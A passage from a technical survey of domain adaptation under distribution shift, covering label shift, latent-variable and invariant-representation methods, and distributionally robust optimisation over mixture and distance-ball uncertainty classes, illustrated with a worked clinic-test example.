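and both h and q are unknown. Lang and Liu's Lemma 1 states that Q(x) and the source distribution nevertheless determine both of them, and hence the whole target distribution, under three conditions:

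1. For every h in the permitted class and every outcome y, the product h(x) · P(x|y) is a proper probability distribution, so it sums to one over x.
2. The distributions P(x|y) for the different outcomes are linearly independent.
3. Every outcome has positive probability in the target.

The proof relies mainly on the first condition. Suppose two pairs, (h, q) and (h′, q′), give the same Q(x), with h and h′ positive everywhere. Let m(x) and m′(x) be the mixtures Σ_y q(y) · P(x|y) and Σ_y q′(y) · P(x|y), so that Q = h·m = h′·m′. Since h′ · P(x|y) sums to one for every y, h′·m does too, so m/m′ averages 1 over the target. By the same reasoning, so does m′/m. A positive quantity and its reciprocal can both average 1 only if the quantity always equals 1. So m = m′, which gives h = h′, and linear independence gives q = q′.

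For a test with only two results, the first condition forces h to be 1, and the assumption is no more general than label shift. The three-result test from earlier leaves some freedom. In the source, a third of patients get each result, and the illness probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the target's results are as follows:

| Test result | Share among ill, source | Share among healthy, source | Share of all patients, target |
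|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2/15 | 8/15 | 21% |
| Unclear | 5/15 | 5/15 | 40% |
| Positive | 8/15 | 2/15 | 39% |

Label shift cannot explain the 40% share of unclear results, because a third of both the ill and the healthy get an unclear result, whatever their proportions. Under general conditional shift, h must be 0.40/(1/3) = 1.2 for unclear results. The first condition then makes h 0.9 for positive and negative results. The positive share gives 0.39 = 0.9 × (2 + 6π)/15, so the prevalence π is 75%. Someone who wrongly assumed label shift would estimate the prevalence as 64% from the positive share and 81% from the negative share.

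The factor h cancels from the conditional outcome distribution:

Q(y|x) = q(y) · P(x|y) / Σ_k q(k) · P(x|k).

Lang and Liu therefore need to estimate only the target proportions and the source probabilities P(y|x), for which they use a neural network. But the factor must be the same for every outcome, so the assumption fails if ill people develop new symptoms and healthy people do not.

### Latent variables shared by several sources

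Models with *latent variables* are meant to handle more complicated changes. They assume that a few unobserved quantities, such as the shape of an object and the background in a photograph, generate the covariates, and that populations differ only in the distributions of these quantities. Data from several source populations can then show which quantities vary.

*Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some latent variables have the same distribution in every population and others differ. Each variable that differs is a monotonic transformation of a standard version whose distribution is the same everywhere, and the outcome depends only on the standard versions and the unchanging variables. Suppose two hospitals measure the same blood protein with differently calibrated machines. If the calibrations are increasing functions and true protein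 levels have the same distribution in both hospitals, a patient at the 90th percentile in one corresponds to a patient at the 90th percentile in the other, so unlabelled measurements are enough to convert one machine's readings into the other's. But if one hospital has sicker patients, matching percentiles removes a real difference. The model excludes this case because it requires P(Y) to be the same in all populations.

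Kong and colleagues prove that unlabelled data from at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different populations identify the n varying latent variables, up to relabelling and rescaling. In simulations with n = 2, the average correlation between the true and recovered varying variables rose from 0.67 with three populations to 0.91 with nine.

On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, their method averaged 93.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a model trained only on the sources. However, the theorem requires nine populations when n = 4, the value they used, and PACS has only four. Their classifier alone scored 82.1%. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions on target images raised this to 92.0%, and the latent-variable model added only the last 1.5 points. The benchmark is evidence that the whole method works on such images, but not that it recovers the latent variables.

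Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, allow any part of the latent distribution to change, including P(Y). They point out that finding all the latent variables relevant to the outcome is not enough. The clinic has the same problem: its single test result is obviously relevant, but the prevalence is 59% or 75% depending on whether Y given X or X given Y stays fixed. They therefore separate the outcome's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In their example, where the outcome is whether a picture shows a horse, a saddle is an effect. The target probabilities then satisfy

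Q(y|x) ∝ Q(effects | y, other causes) · Q(y | causes).

To identify the two factors, Ng and colleagues use an equation like the one for label shift, but within groups of cases that have the same causes:

Q(effects | causes, other causes) = Σ_y Q(effects | y, other causes) · Q(y | causes).

Unlabelled target data determine the left side once the encoder has recovered the latent variables. To solve for the right side, Ng and colleagues assume that Q(effects | y, other causes) varies between populations through only a few parameters, that there are many sources from which to learn this pattern, and that the distributions for different outcomes are linearly independent. If the outcome has no effects among the latent variables, the equation contains no information about Q(y | causes), which again could be anything.

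Recovering the latent variables also requires at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different populations, where n is now the number of all latent variables and m is the number of direct links in the network that connects them and the outcome. Four latent variables therefore require at least nine populations. Ng and colleagues improved on Kong and colleagues' average accuracy by about one percentage point on Office-Home, another image benchmark with four populations, but the theorem cannot apply there to any model with two or more latent variables.

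### Invariant representations

Another approach looks for a transformation Z = g(X) that has the same distribution in the source and the target, and trains a classifier on Z using source labels. The hope is that a classifier that works on the source will also work on a target that now looks identical. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample:

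- Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below.
- Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above.

The rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is right everywhere in both populations. If g adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both populations become uniform between 0 and 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Every classifier on Z is therefore right in exactly one population at each point, so its source and target errors sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%.

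Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain how a representation can break the covariate-shift assumption even when the assumption holds for X. The outcome distribution at a value z is an average over all the inputs that g maps to z:

Q(y|z) = Σ_{x: g(x)=z} P(y|x) · Q(x) / Σ_{x: g(x)=z} Q(x).

The weights in this average are target probabilities, which generally differ from the source probabilities. Suppose g maps both test results to a single value. This representation is invariant, but even if the covariate-shift assumption holds for X, the probability of illness given Z is 50% in the source clinic and 59% in the target clinic.

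Johansson and colleagues note that only an invertible g preserves the assumption for all possible source and target distributions. But an invertible g also preserves every difference between the distributions of X, so it cannot make them equal unless they already were. Aligning different distributions therefore requires discarding information. This is harmless if the information is irrelevant to the outcome, but if the source lacks some kinds of target input, source labels cannot be used to determine what is relevant for those inputs.

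Aligning Z across populations also forces errors when class proportions differ. If Z has the same distribution in both populations, any classifier on Z predicts illness equally often in both. When the true prevalences are 50% and 75%, that rate must be wrong in at least one population, and the classifier's error rates in the two populations sum to at least 25%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound on this sum that also covers imperfect alignment, but for these prevalences and perfect alignment it guarantees only about 2.4%.

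They also trained an adversarial network on three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Such a network learns features that a second network cannot use to distinguish source from target. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations, then gradually fell. Source accuracy kept improving, so someone without target labels would not know when to stop training.

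### What unlabelled data can refute

Given overlap, no target covariate distribution can contradict the covariate-shift assumption, because P(y|x) can be paired with any Q(x). If 5% of target patients tested positive, the implied prevalence would be 23%, and if 95% did, it would be 77%, both of which are possible.

Label shift can fail such a check, because it requires Q(x) to be a weighted average of the source's distributions of x within each class. The share of positive tests must lie between 20%, when nobody is ill, and 80%, when everybody is. If 90% of target patients tested positive, the prevalence would have to be (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.17, which is impossible. With richer covariates, label shift can fail in more ways, as the unclear test results showed. General conditional shift is harder to refute. In that example, some choice of h and π fits any three shares unless one of the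 clear results is more than four times as common as the other.

Label shift can be false even when it passes the check that Lipton and colleagues propose, which reweights the source examples by the estimated w(y) and compares their covariates with the target's. A large difference refutes the assumption, but Lipton and colleagues also treat a small difference as a sign that label shift is true or a good approximation. In the clinic example, the difference is zero, and it would still be zero if covariate shift were the true assumption and the prevalence were 59%. Kouw and Loog are right that such assumptions cannot be verified without target labels.

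Some procedures that sound like tests of label shift assume it. Lipton and colleagues also compare the distribution of a classifier's outputs in the source and the target. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the outputs have the same distribution exactly when the class proportions are the same. The comparison therefore tests whether the proportions have changed, assuming that P(X|Y) has not. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explicitly states that a change in P(X) implies a change in P(Y) if P(X|Y) is fixed. Without that condition, the extra positive tests in the target clinic might come from a second disease that triggers the test, with the prevalence of the first still at 50%.

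A few target labels can test assumptions that unlimited unlabelled data cannot. Among patients with a negative test, 20% are ill under the covariate-shift assumption and 43% under label shift. Suppose doctors follow up 40 such patients and reject covariate shift if at least 13 turn out to be ill. They will wrongly reject it about 4% of the time if it holds, and correctly reject it more than 90% of the time if label shift holds. Rejecting covariate shift does not establish label shift, however, since the true figure could be 35% or 60%.

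*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks whether a previously proposed correction, perhaps from a regulator's specification, is consistent with outcomes as they arrive one at a time. It does not estimate the size of the shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) introduces DataShifts, an algorithm that estimates the sizes of both the covariate shift and a version of the conditional outcome shift that remains well defined without overlap. Estimating the conditional outcome shift requires outcomes from both populations, so this estimate is useful for studying past shifts but not for a target without labels.

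### How often Y given X changes in real data

The target's inputs cannot show whether Y given X has changed, but cases where researchers later obtained the outcomes give some idea of how often it does. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in Y given X were the most common kind of shift, and the main problem in 80% of 169 source-target pairs. They also observed that existing benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, so methods that did well on those benchmarks might not do well on these datasets.

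*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers an explanation for why tables and images differ. People label the same image consistently wherever it comes from, so image datasets differ mostly in X. Tables often omit variables that affect the outcome, and the distribution of those variables can vary from place to place. For example, if a second disease also triggers the clinic's test, the probability of illness after a positive result depends on how common that disease is. Recording the second disease as a covariate could turn the conditional outcome shift into a covariate shift. How often conditional outcome shift occurs therefore depends partly on which variables people record.

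More recent evidence is less direct. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tabular prediction, with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on nine numerical datasets. Both models were more accurate on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with conditional outcome shift. This is consistent with conditional shifts reducing accuracy more, but the two groups contain different prediction tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

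Jin and colleagues found that the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift in the replication studies they analysed. Liu and colleagues, however, studied populations that nobody had tried to keep similar. For tabular data from different places, the covariate-shift assumption needs a specific justification, though five datasets are too few to show how often it fails in general.

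### The value of a correct assumption

When an identifying assumption holds, it gives the best possible predictor for the target, at least with enough data. It can also have good support from outside the data. If a laboratory has checked that a test detects the same share of ill patients in both clinics and has the same false-alarm rate in both, label shift is a reasonable assumption, and ignoring it would waste information.

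The benefit depends on the decision. If all errors count equally, both assumptions recommend the same rule in the clinic, which is to declare a patient ill exactly when the test is positive. Suppose instead that treating a healthy patient costs 1 and failing to treat an ill one costs 2. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of illness exceeds one third. Patients with a negative test are below this threshold under the covariate-shift assumption (20%) and above it under label shift (43%). The average costs per patient are:

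| Policy | If the covariate-shift assumption holds | If label shift holds |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients who test positive | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Treat everyone | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Relying on the wrong assumption increases the loss per patient by 0.14 in one case and 0.10 in the other. If the doctors do not know which assumption holds and must choose one of these policies, treating only the positives limits the loss to at most 0.35 per patient. But if label shift holds, this cautious policy loses 0.10 more per patient than the one they would have chosen had they known.

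## Uncertainty classes and mixtures of source outcome distributions

The doctors who could not tell which of two assumptions held compared the maximum cost of each policy under both. They were using an uncertainty class with two members. An *uncertainty class* C is a set of candidate target distributions, and the *worst-case risk* of a predictor h is its highest expected loss under any of them:

R_C(h) = max_{T ∈ C} E_T[ℓ(h(X), Y)].

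*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) means choosing the predictor whose worst-case risk is smallest. If the true target Q belongs to C, then Q is one of the distributions over which we took the maximum, so

R_Q(h) ≤ R_C(h).

This guarantee holds for every predictor, and we do not need to know which member of the class is the true target. If Q lies outside the class, the guarantee does not apply to the target risk.

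### A band around the source probabilities

The simplest class for the target clinic contains all probabilities of illness within δ of the source clinic's, which are 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one. The target inputs fix the share of positive tests at 65%.

| Band δ | Ill among positives | Ill among negatives | Prevalence | Worst-case error of "ill if positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
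| 0 | 80% | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 70–90% | 10–30% | 49–69% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 55–100% | 0–45% | 36–81% | 45% |
| 1 | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 100% |

Setting the band δ to 0 gives the covariate-shift assumption, and setting it to 1 assumes nothing. The class includes the label-shift answer (92% of positives and 43% of negatives ill) once δ reaches about 0.23. The guarantee can be loose. If label shift holds, the rule "ill if positive" is wrong for 20% of patients, but a band of 0.25 guarantees only an error rate of at most 45%, because the worst candidate shifts both probabilities in the direction that increases this rule's error.

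A band can also show how large a shift it would take to overturn a conclusion. For δ up to 0.2, the lowest possible prevalence is 0.59 − δ, so the claim that more than half of the target's patients are ill holds for any δ below 0.09.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, do this for randomised trials. They have outcomes from the trial but only covariates from the target population, and they want the average treatment effect in the target. The effect may differ there because of unrecorded patient characteristics, or because ordinary clinics deliver the treatment differently. Their band requires the target's conditional density to be between 1/Λ and Λ times the trial's at every outcome value. They suggest reporting the smallest Λ at which the possible effects include zero.

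In the clinic, Λ = 1.5 allows between 70% and 87% of positives and between 13% and 30% of negatives to be ill, which gives a prevalence of 50–67%. The additive band lets a probability reach 0 or 1, which no finite Λ allows. Λ must be at least 2.6 to include the label-shift answer, because label shift reduces the healthy share of positives from 20% to 7.7%. Two bands that seem equally wide can therefore exclude different target distributions.

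### Partial identification

Economists have studied such intervals under the name *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified if its identified set is smaller than its logical range but larger than a single point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces early examples to 1934, when Ragnar Frisch derived bounds on the slope of a regression line whose covariate is measured with error. But for most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing and adopted whatever assumptions gave a single answer.

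Manski's 1989 work on missing outcomes begins with no assumption about the missing values. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a share r of people have recorded outcomes, and those outcomes average m. The population average then lies between mr and mr + (1 − r), an interval as wide as the missing share. In the target clinic every outcome is missing, so r = 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies this to an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about non-respondents, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If they had the same preferences as respondents, it was 54.4%.

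*Bounded-variation assumptions* fall between these extremes. They limit how much the averages of respondents and non-respondents can differ. The clinic's band is one such assumption, with source patients as the respondents and target patients as the non-respondents. If we let non-respondents differ from respondents by up to five percentage points in either direction, Trump's support was between about 49.5% and 59.3%, and we can no longer tell from the poll who was ahead.

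The five points are hard to justify. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 earlier state-level polls, but past errors are a good guide to new ones only if the elections are alike. They think following up non-respondents could help, as following up a few target patients would help the clinic.

Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the *Law of Decreasing Credibility*. Critics of weak assumptions usually complain that the resulting intervals are useless. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose worst-case calculations for survey non-response in 1954, later decided that the errors they allowed for were too large to be useful. Dominitz and Manski accept that one can also assume too little, and call it nihilism to ignore credible information that would shrink the set of possible values. They also report finding no machine-learning work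 on missing data that settled for partial identification. The mixture class is close to an exception, because it replaces the missing target outcomes with a set of possible distributions.

### The mixture class

The width of a band has to come from somewhere, and with several labelled sources the differences between them suggest which changes are plausible. Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use the class

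C = { (Q(X), T(Y|X)) : T(y|x) = Σ_l q_l · P_l(y|x), with q_l ≥ 0 and Σ_l q_l = 1 }.

Every candidate in the uncertainty class has the target's covariate distribution. Each candidate's conditional outcome distribution is a weighted average of the sources' conditional outcome distributions, with the same weights at every covariate value x.

Suppose there is a second source clinic where many ill patients take a medicine that suppresses the test's signal. There, 60% of negatives and 40% of positives are ill. If the original clinic has weight q, a candidate's probabilities of illness are

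- 0.6 − 0.4q after a negative test
- 0.4 + 0.4q after a positive test.

With 65% of the target's patients testing positive, the prevalence is 0.47 + 0.12q, so it lies between 47% and 59%.

Suppose a share q of the target's patients resemble those of the first clinic and the rest resemble those of the second. If the test comes back positive equally often in both groups, each group makes up the same share of the positives as of the negatives, so the target's outcome distribution given the test result is a fixed-weight average of the two clinics' distributions. If one group tests positive more often, the weights have to depend on the test result.

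Someone who knows roughly how the target resembles the sources can shrink the class. Wang and colleagues restrict the weights to a region H, for example those within a distance ρ of a prior guess:

H = { q : ‖q − q_prior‖₂ ≤ ρ }.

With prior weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the first clinic's weight must be between 0.56 and 0.84, which narrows the prevalence to 54–57%. A few labelled target examples can help choose the prior weights. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, restrict the weights in the same way. They also let the covariate distribution differ slightly from that of the observed target inputs, since a small sample may represent the target poorly.

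Wang and colleagues also consider a wider class, which requires only the conditional mean to be a weighted average:

E_T[Y|X] = Σ_l q_l · E_{P_l}[Y|X].

Widening the class changes nothing for a yes-or-no outcome, because the mean determines the distribution, but it can matter a great deal for a numerical one. Suppose similar patients recover in 10 days in one hospital and in 20 days in another. Under an equal mixture, half of them recover in 10 days and half in 20. The wider class also includes a target where everyone recovers in 15 days, which is surely the more natural compromise.

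The wider class places no limit on the spread of outcomes around their mean, so the worst-case squared error can be infinite. Wang and colleagues avoid this by measuring performance as E[Y² − (Y − f(X))²], the improvement in expected squared error over always predicting zero. This equals E[2Y·f(X) − f(X)²], which depends on the outcomes only through their conditional mean.

### Origins in the maximin effect

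The idea of guarding against all weighted averages of the sources goes back to Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. They studied a linear regression, Y = X·B + noise, whose coefficients B differ between groups of observations or change over time. Ordinary least squares fits the pooled data well on average but may fail badly for some values of B. Their *maximin effect* is instead the single coefficient vector that explains as much variance as possible under the least favourable B.

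In one example, Meinshausen and Bühlmann predict the euro–dollar exchange rate a minute ahead from the recent prices of twelve financial instruments. The least-squares model had only 60 coefficients and more than half a million training observations. It predicted well at the start of the training period, then less well, and did much worse on later data. For the maximin estimate, they split the training period into three equal blocks and maximised the explained variance in the worst one. The maximin estimate's accuracy was steadier and persisted on the later data. This is a single series, so it doesn't show how often the method helps.

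Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the maximin effect depends only on the *convex hull* of the possible coefficients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For linear models, averaging coefficients is the same as averaging conditional means, so this set is an early version of Wang and colleagues' wider class. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann assumed that the covariates have the same distribution throughout. Wang and colleagues allowed covariate shift and any regression method, and Guo and colleagues treated categorical outcomes.

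### The worst case is a single source

The mixture class has infinitely many members, but finding the worst one is easy. Pairing the target covariate distribution with source l's conditional outcome distribution gives a *source-completed target*. Write R_l(h) for the predictor's risk under it:

R_l(h) = E_{X ~ Q} E_{Y ~ P_l(·|X)}[ℓ(h(X), Y)].

The risk under a mixture is Σ_l q_l · R_l(h), because expected loss is linear in the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the corresponding source has all the weight. Therefore

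R_C(h) = max_l R_l(h).

For the two source clinics and the four rules that assign one label to each test result, the errors are:

| Rule | First clinic's probabilities | Second clinic's probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill if positive | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Ill if negative | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Everyone is ill | 41% | 53% | 53% |
| Nobody is ill | 59% | 47% | 59% |

Of these four rules, DRO selects "everyone is ill". The worst source for one rule may not be the worst for another, so minimising the maximum differs from fitting a model to a single source.

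Adding a source cannot lower a predictor's worst-case risk, because it can only enlarge the class. The second clinic raised the worst-case error of "ill if positive" from 20% to 60%. The error would be just as high if that clinic had simply recorded its diagnoses badly, so one unreliable source can determine the procedure's outcome.

Prior weights reduce this sensitivity. The worst case then falls on the edge of H and may be a mixture of sources rather than a single one. With the restriction above, the first clinic has a weight of at least 0.56, and the worst-case error of "ill if positive" falls to 38%, which makes it the best of the four rules.

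### Group DRO mixes joint distributions

Group DRO is an earlier method that uses labelled data from several sources but no target inputs. Its class consists of mixtures of the whole joint distributions:

C_GDRO = { Σ_l γ_l · P_l(X, Y) : γ_l ≥ 0, Σ_l γ_l = 1 }.

Mixing joint distributions also mixes the conditionals, but with weights that vary with x. By Bayes' rule, the conditional outcome distribution of such a mixture is

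Σ_l η_l(x) · P_l(y|x), where η_l(x) = γ_l · P_l(x) / Σ_k γ_k · P_k(x).

A source therefore has more influence at covariate values that are common in that source. If every source has the same covariate distribution as the target, the densities cancel, so η_l(x) = γ_l and the two classes are the same. Under covariate shift, the classes differ in both the covariate distribution and the conditional outcome distribution given the covariates.

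In the first clinic, 50% of tests are positive. If 90% are positive in the second, the only joint mixture that matches the target's 65% positive rate gives the first clinic a weight of 0.625. The first clinic then supplies 89% of the mixture's negatives but only 48% of its positives. In this mixture, the probability of illness is 24% after a negative test and 59% after a positive one. No fixed-weight average of the two clinics' illness probabilities gives this result, because in such an average the probabilities after a negative and a positive test always add up to 100%.

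All other members of the Group DRO class have the wrong share of positive tests, so Group DRO guards against covariate distributions that the target inputs already rule out. Its worst case is again a single source, but with that source's own covariate distribution.

In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues varied the first source's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. Their method had a lower worst-case risk than both Group DRO and a model fitted to the pooled data. However, they measured worst-case risk over the mixture class, the same quantity their method minimises. The simulation shows that the difference between the classes matters, but it does not show that real targets resemble fixed-weight mixtures.

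Group DRO has the practical advantage that every source supplies real pairs (X, Y) from the distributions that determine its worst case. Wang and colleagues point out that no such pairs are available from a source-completed target when the covariates have shifted, so its risk has to be estimated indirectly.

### Targets outside the mixture class

Suppose that in the real target 20% of negatives and 40% of positives are ill. Each figure occurs in one of the source clinics. But no fixed-weight mixture of the clinics gives both, because the 20% requires putting all the weight on the first clinic and the 40% requires putting none on it.

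The guarantee then fails. DRO selected "everyone is ill" because that rule's error was at most 53% for every distribution in the class, but in this target 33% of patients are ill, so the rule is wrong for 67%.

Exact containment becomes less likely as the covariates become richer. For a yes-or-no outcome and m possible covariate values, a conditional outcome distribution consists of m probabilities that can vary independently, while the mixtures of L sources have at most L − 1 degrees of freedom. With two sources and a test with two results, the mixtures form a line segment inside a square. If the covariates are the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, there are about a million probabilities, and even with a hundred sources, nearly all combinations would lie outside the class.

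If the target is just outside the class, though, its risk can exceed R_C(h) only slightly. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, and some member of the class has probabilities of illness that differ from the target's by ε on average over the target's patients. The target risk is then at most R_C(h) + ε. In the example, the nearest member is the second clinic's conditional. It matches the target for patients who test positive and differs by 0.4 for the 35% of patients who test negative, so ε = 0.14. The bound is 0.53 + 0.14 = 0.67, which equals the error that occurred. The bound therefore depends on how far the target is from the class, which cannot be determined from the target inputs either.

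### Weights that depend on the covariates

Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*, let the weights vary with x, but not arbitrarily. Their motivation is genetic risk prediction for people of mixed ancestry. More than 90% of participants in UK Biobank, a large health database, are of European descent, and the effect of a genetic variant on disease risk can differ between ancestries. A patient's genetic markers indicate which source population they most resemble, so the right weights probably differ between patients.

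They start from the assumption that the target is a mixture of the sources' joint distributions, with unknown weights ρ_l:

Q(X, Y) = Σ_l ρ_l · P_l(X, Y).

The target's covariate distribution is then the same mixture of the sources' covariate distributions. Zhan and colleagues choose the weights that make the target covariates most probable and use them in the formula for η_l(x). In the clinic example, the 65% share of positives gives ρ = 0.625 for the first clinic, which leads to illness probabilities of 24% and 59%.

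This is an identifying assumption because it determines Q(Y|X) if the sources' covariate distributions differ enough to determine the weights. The target inputs can refute part of it. If only 40% of target patients tested positive, no mixture of clinics with positive rates of 50% and 90% would fit. But as with label shift, a good fit supports only the claim about X.

Zhan and colleagues therefore build an uncertainty class around their best guess:

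T(y|x) = (1 − s) · Σ_l η_l(x) · P_l(y|x) + s · Σ_l δ_l · P_l(y|x), with 0 ≤ s ≤ s_max.

The weights δ_l are the same for every x and can take any values that sum to one. Setting s_max = 0 means trusting the joint mixture completely. Setting it to 1 admits every fixed-weight mixture and keeps the best guess in the class, even when that guess is not a fixed-weight mixture.

With s_max = 0.2, the worst-case error of "ill if positive" is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 40%, while that of "everyone is ill" stays at 53%, so DRO now selects "ill if positive". The smaller class gives a more useful rule, but it still excludes the target with illness probabilities of 20% and 40%, for which "ill if positive" is wrong for 46% of patients.

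### Does the class avoid identifying assumptions?

Guo and colleagues introduce the mixture class as something to use "instead of making identifiability assumptions". They replace an assumed equality that would determine Q(Y|X) with the assumption that the target belongs to the class, which they acknowledge the guarantee requires. The target inputs can test neither assumption, because they are compatible with every conditional outcome distribution. Han and colleagues make the general point that guarantees without target labels depend on restricting the possible targets before any labels are collected.

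Containment is a weaker assumption than saying that the target has the same conditional outcome distribution as a particular source, because that is the special case where one source has weight 1. But it is not weaker than every identifying assumption. Label shift from the first clinic gives illness probabilities of 43% and 92%, which add up to 135%, so it lies outside the class formed by the two clinics. Under label shift, the rule "nobody is ill" would be wrong for 75% of patients, compared with 59% in the worst case over the class.

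All sources have labels, so one can get some indirect evidence by checking whether each source's conditional is close to a mixture of the others. If it usually is, that is a reason to expect the same of a new population that was selected in a similar way. It is weak evidence if the target differs from the sources in some obvious respect, such as being in another country.

With one source, the only possible weight is 1, so the class has a single member, and using it is the same as making the covariate-shift assumption. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose dividing the source by a natural grouping variable, such as a demographic attribute, or drawing random subsamples from it, and treating the parts as separate sources. The argument for random subsamples is that a source may contain several hidden subpopulations, and some subsamples may happen to come mostly from one of them.

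This seems doubtful for subsamples of any reasonable size. If a source consists of two equally large groups, a random sample of 20 people will contain 18 or more from the same group only about once in 2,500 draws. Large random subsamples all have nearly the same conditional outcome distribution, so the class shrinks towards a single member. Small ones differ more, but mostly through sampling error. In the first clinic, for example, the share of ill patients among 100 positives has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Splitting by a recorded variable is more promising because the groups can then really differ.

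Overlap with every source is still necessary. If 5% of target patients get an inconclusive result that the second clinic has never seen, a model fitted to that clinic's data will still output a probability of illness for them, but that probability is extrapolated using the model's assumed form. If we instead allow any probability for these patients, then for a loss between 0 and 1, R_2(h) is known only to within 0.05, and the worst-case risk may be just as uncertain.

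### When the worst-case risk is only partly identified

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a linear model. In each population,

X = A + η and Y = β·X + ξ.

Only the distribution of the shift A differs between populations. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated, because an unrecorded factor can affect both the covariates and the outcome. A change in A can therefore change the distribution of Y given X as well as that of X.

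This uncertainty class contains all targets whose shifts stay within a stated size. The joint distribution that a given shift produces depends on β, and we can estimate β from the training data only in the directions in which the training populations shifted. If the target shifts in a new direction, we may be unable to calculate the worst-case risk over the class, even though we can define the class.

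For example, suppose a blood marker has the same distribution in all training hospitals. Its relation to the outcome could be a real effect β or could come from the unrecorded factor, and we cannot separate the two using the data. If the marker is 3 units higher for everyone in the target, a predictor that gives it a slope of b will be wrong by 3(β − b) on average. If we know only that β is between −2 and 2, the average error could be as large as 3(2 + |b|) in absolute value.

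Kostin and colleagues deal with this by also maximizing the worst-case risk over all parameters that fit the training data. The result is their *worst-case robust risk*. In the example, the unseen shift adds 9(2 + |b|)² to the squared error, which is smallest at b = 0. They prove more generally that when unseen shifts are large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the directions of those shifts. When the shifts are small, it gives those directions some weight, because ignoring useful information also increases the error.

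The second maximum is finite only because we limit the size of β, and we cannot use the training data to check that limit in the unseen directions. Target inputs help somewhat because they show how far the covariates have moved, but they do not reveal β.

Kostin and colleagues tested the method on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells with one of the three predictor genes switched off. The test data contained varying proportions of cells with a different predictor gene switched off.

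When the test data contained only the kind of shift seen in training, two existing methods, anchor regression and DRIG, performed best. Both guard against larger versions of the training shifts. Once unseen shifts were present, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the proportion of unseen shifts. Switching off a gene is a severe intervention, and milder shifts might favour ordinary least squares.

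## Classes built as neighbourhoods of a reference distribution

With only one source, the mixture class has a single member and allows no conditional outcome shift. We can instead choose a reference distribution and let the class contain every distribution within a set distance of it. Such a class is a *ball*, and the distance limit is its *radius*. The band around the source clinic's illness probabilities worked this way, limiting each probability separately. Most of the classes below are defined by the distance between whole joint distributions, which makes it harder to see how much conditional outcome shift they allow.

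### Three measures of distance

Let T be a candidate for the target, P the reference, and z = (x, y) a covariate value together with an outcome. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of T from P is

KL(T‖P) = Σ_z T(z) · ln[T(z)/P(z)].

It is zero only if T = P, has no upper limit, and usually changes if we swap T and P. The *squared Hellinger distance* is

H²(T, P) = Σ_z (√T(z) − √P(z))²,

which is symmetric and never exceeds 2.

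The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total cost of turning P into T by moving probability from point to point:

W(T, P) = min_π Σ π(z, z′) · c(z, z′).

Here π(z, z′) is the amount of probability that moves from z′ to z, and c is the cost per unit. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2021) uses the cost ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′| in its experiments, so κ sets the cost of changing a label.

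KL and Hellinger compare probabilities point by point, without using the distance between points. In the interleaved example from Ben-David and colleagues, source points with label 0 alternate with target points with label 1 at spacing ξ. The KL divergence of the target from the source is infinite and the squared Hellinger distance is 2, however small ξ is. The Wasserstein distance is ξ + κ, because every point moves a distance ξ to its neighbour and changing its label adds κ.

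### How much conditional shift a ball around the source allows

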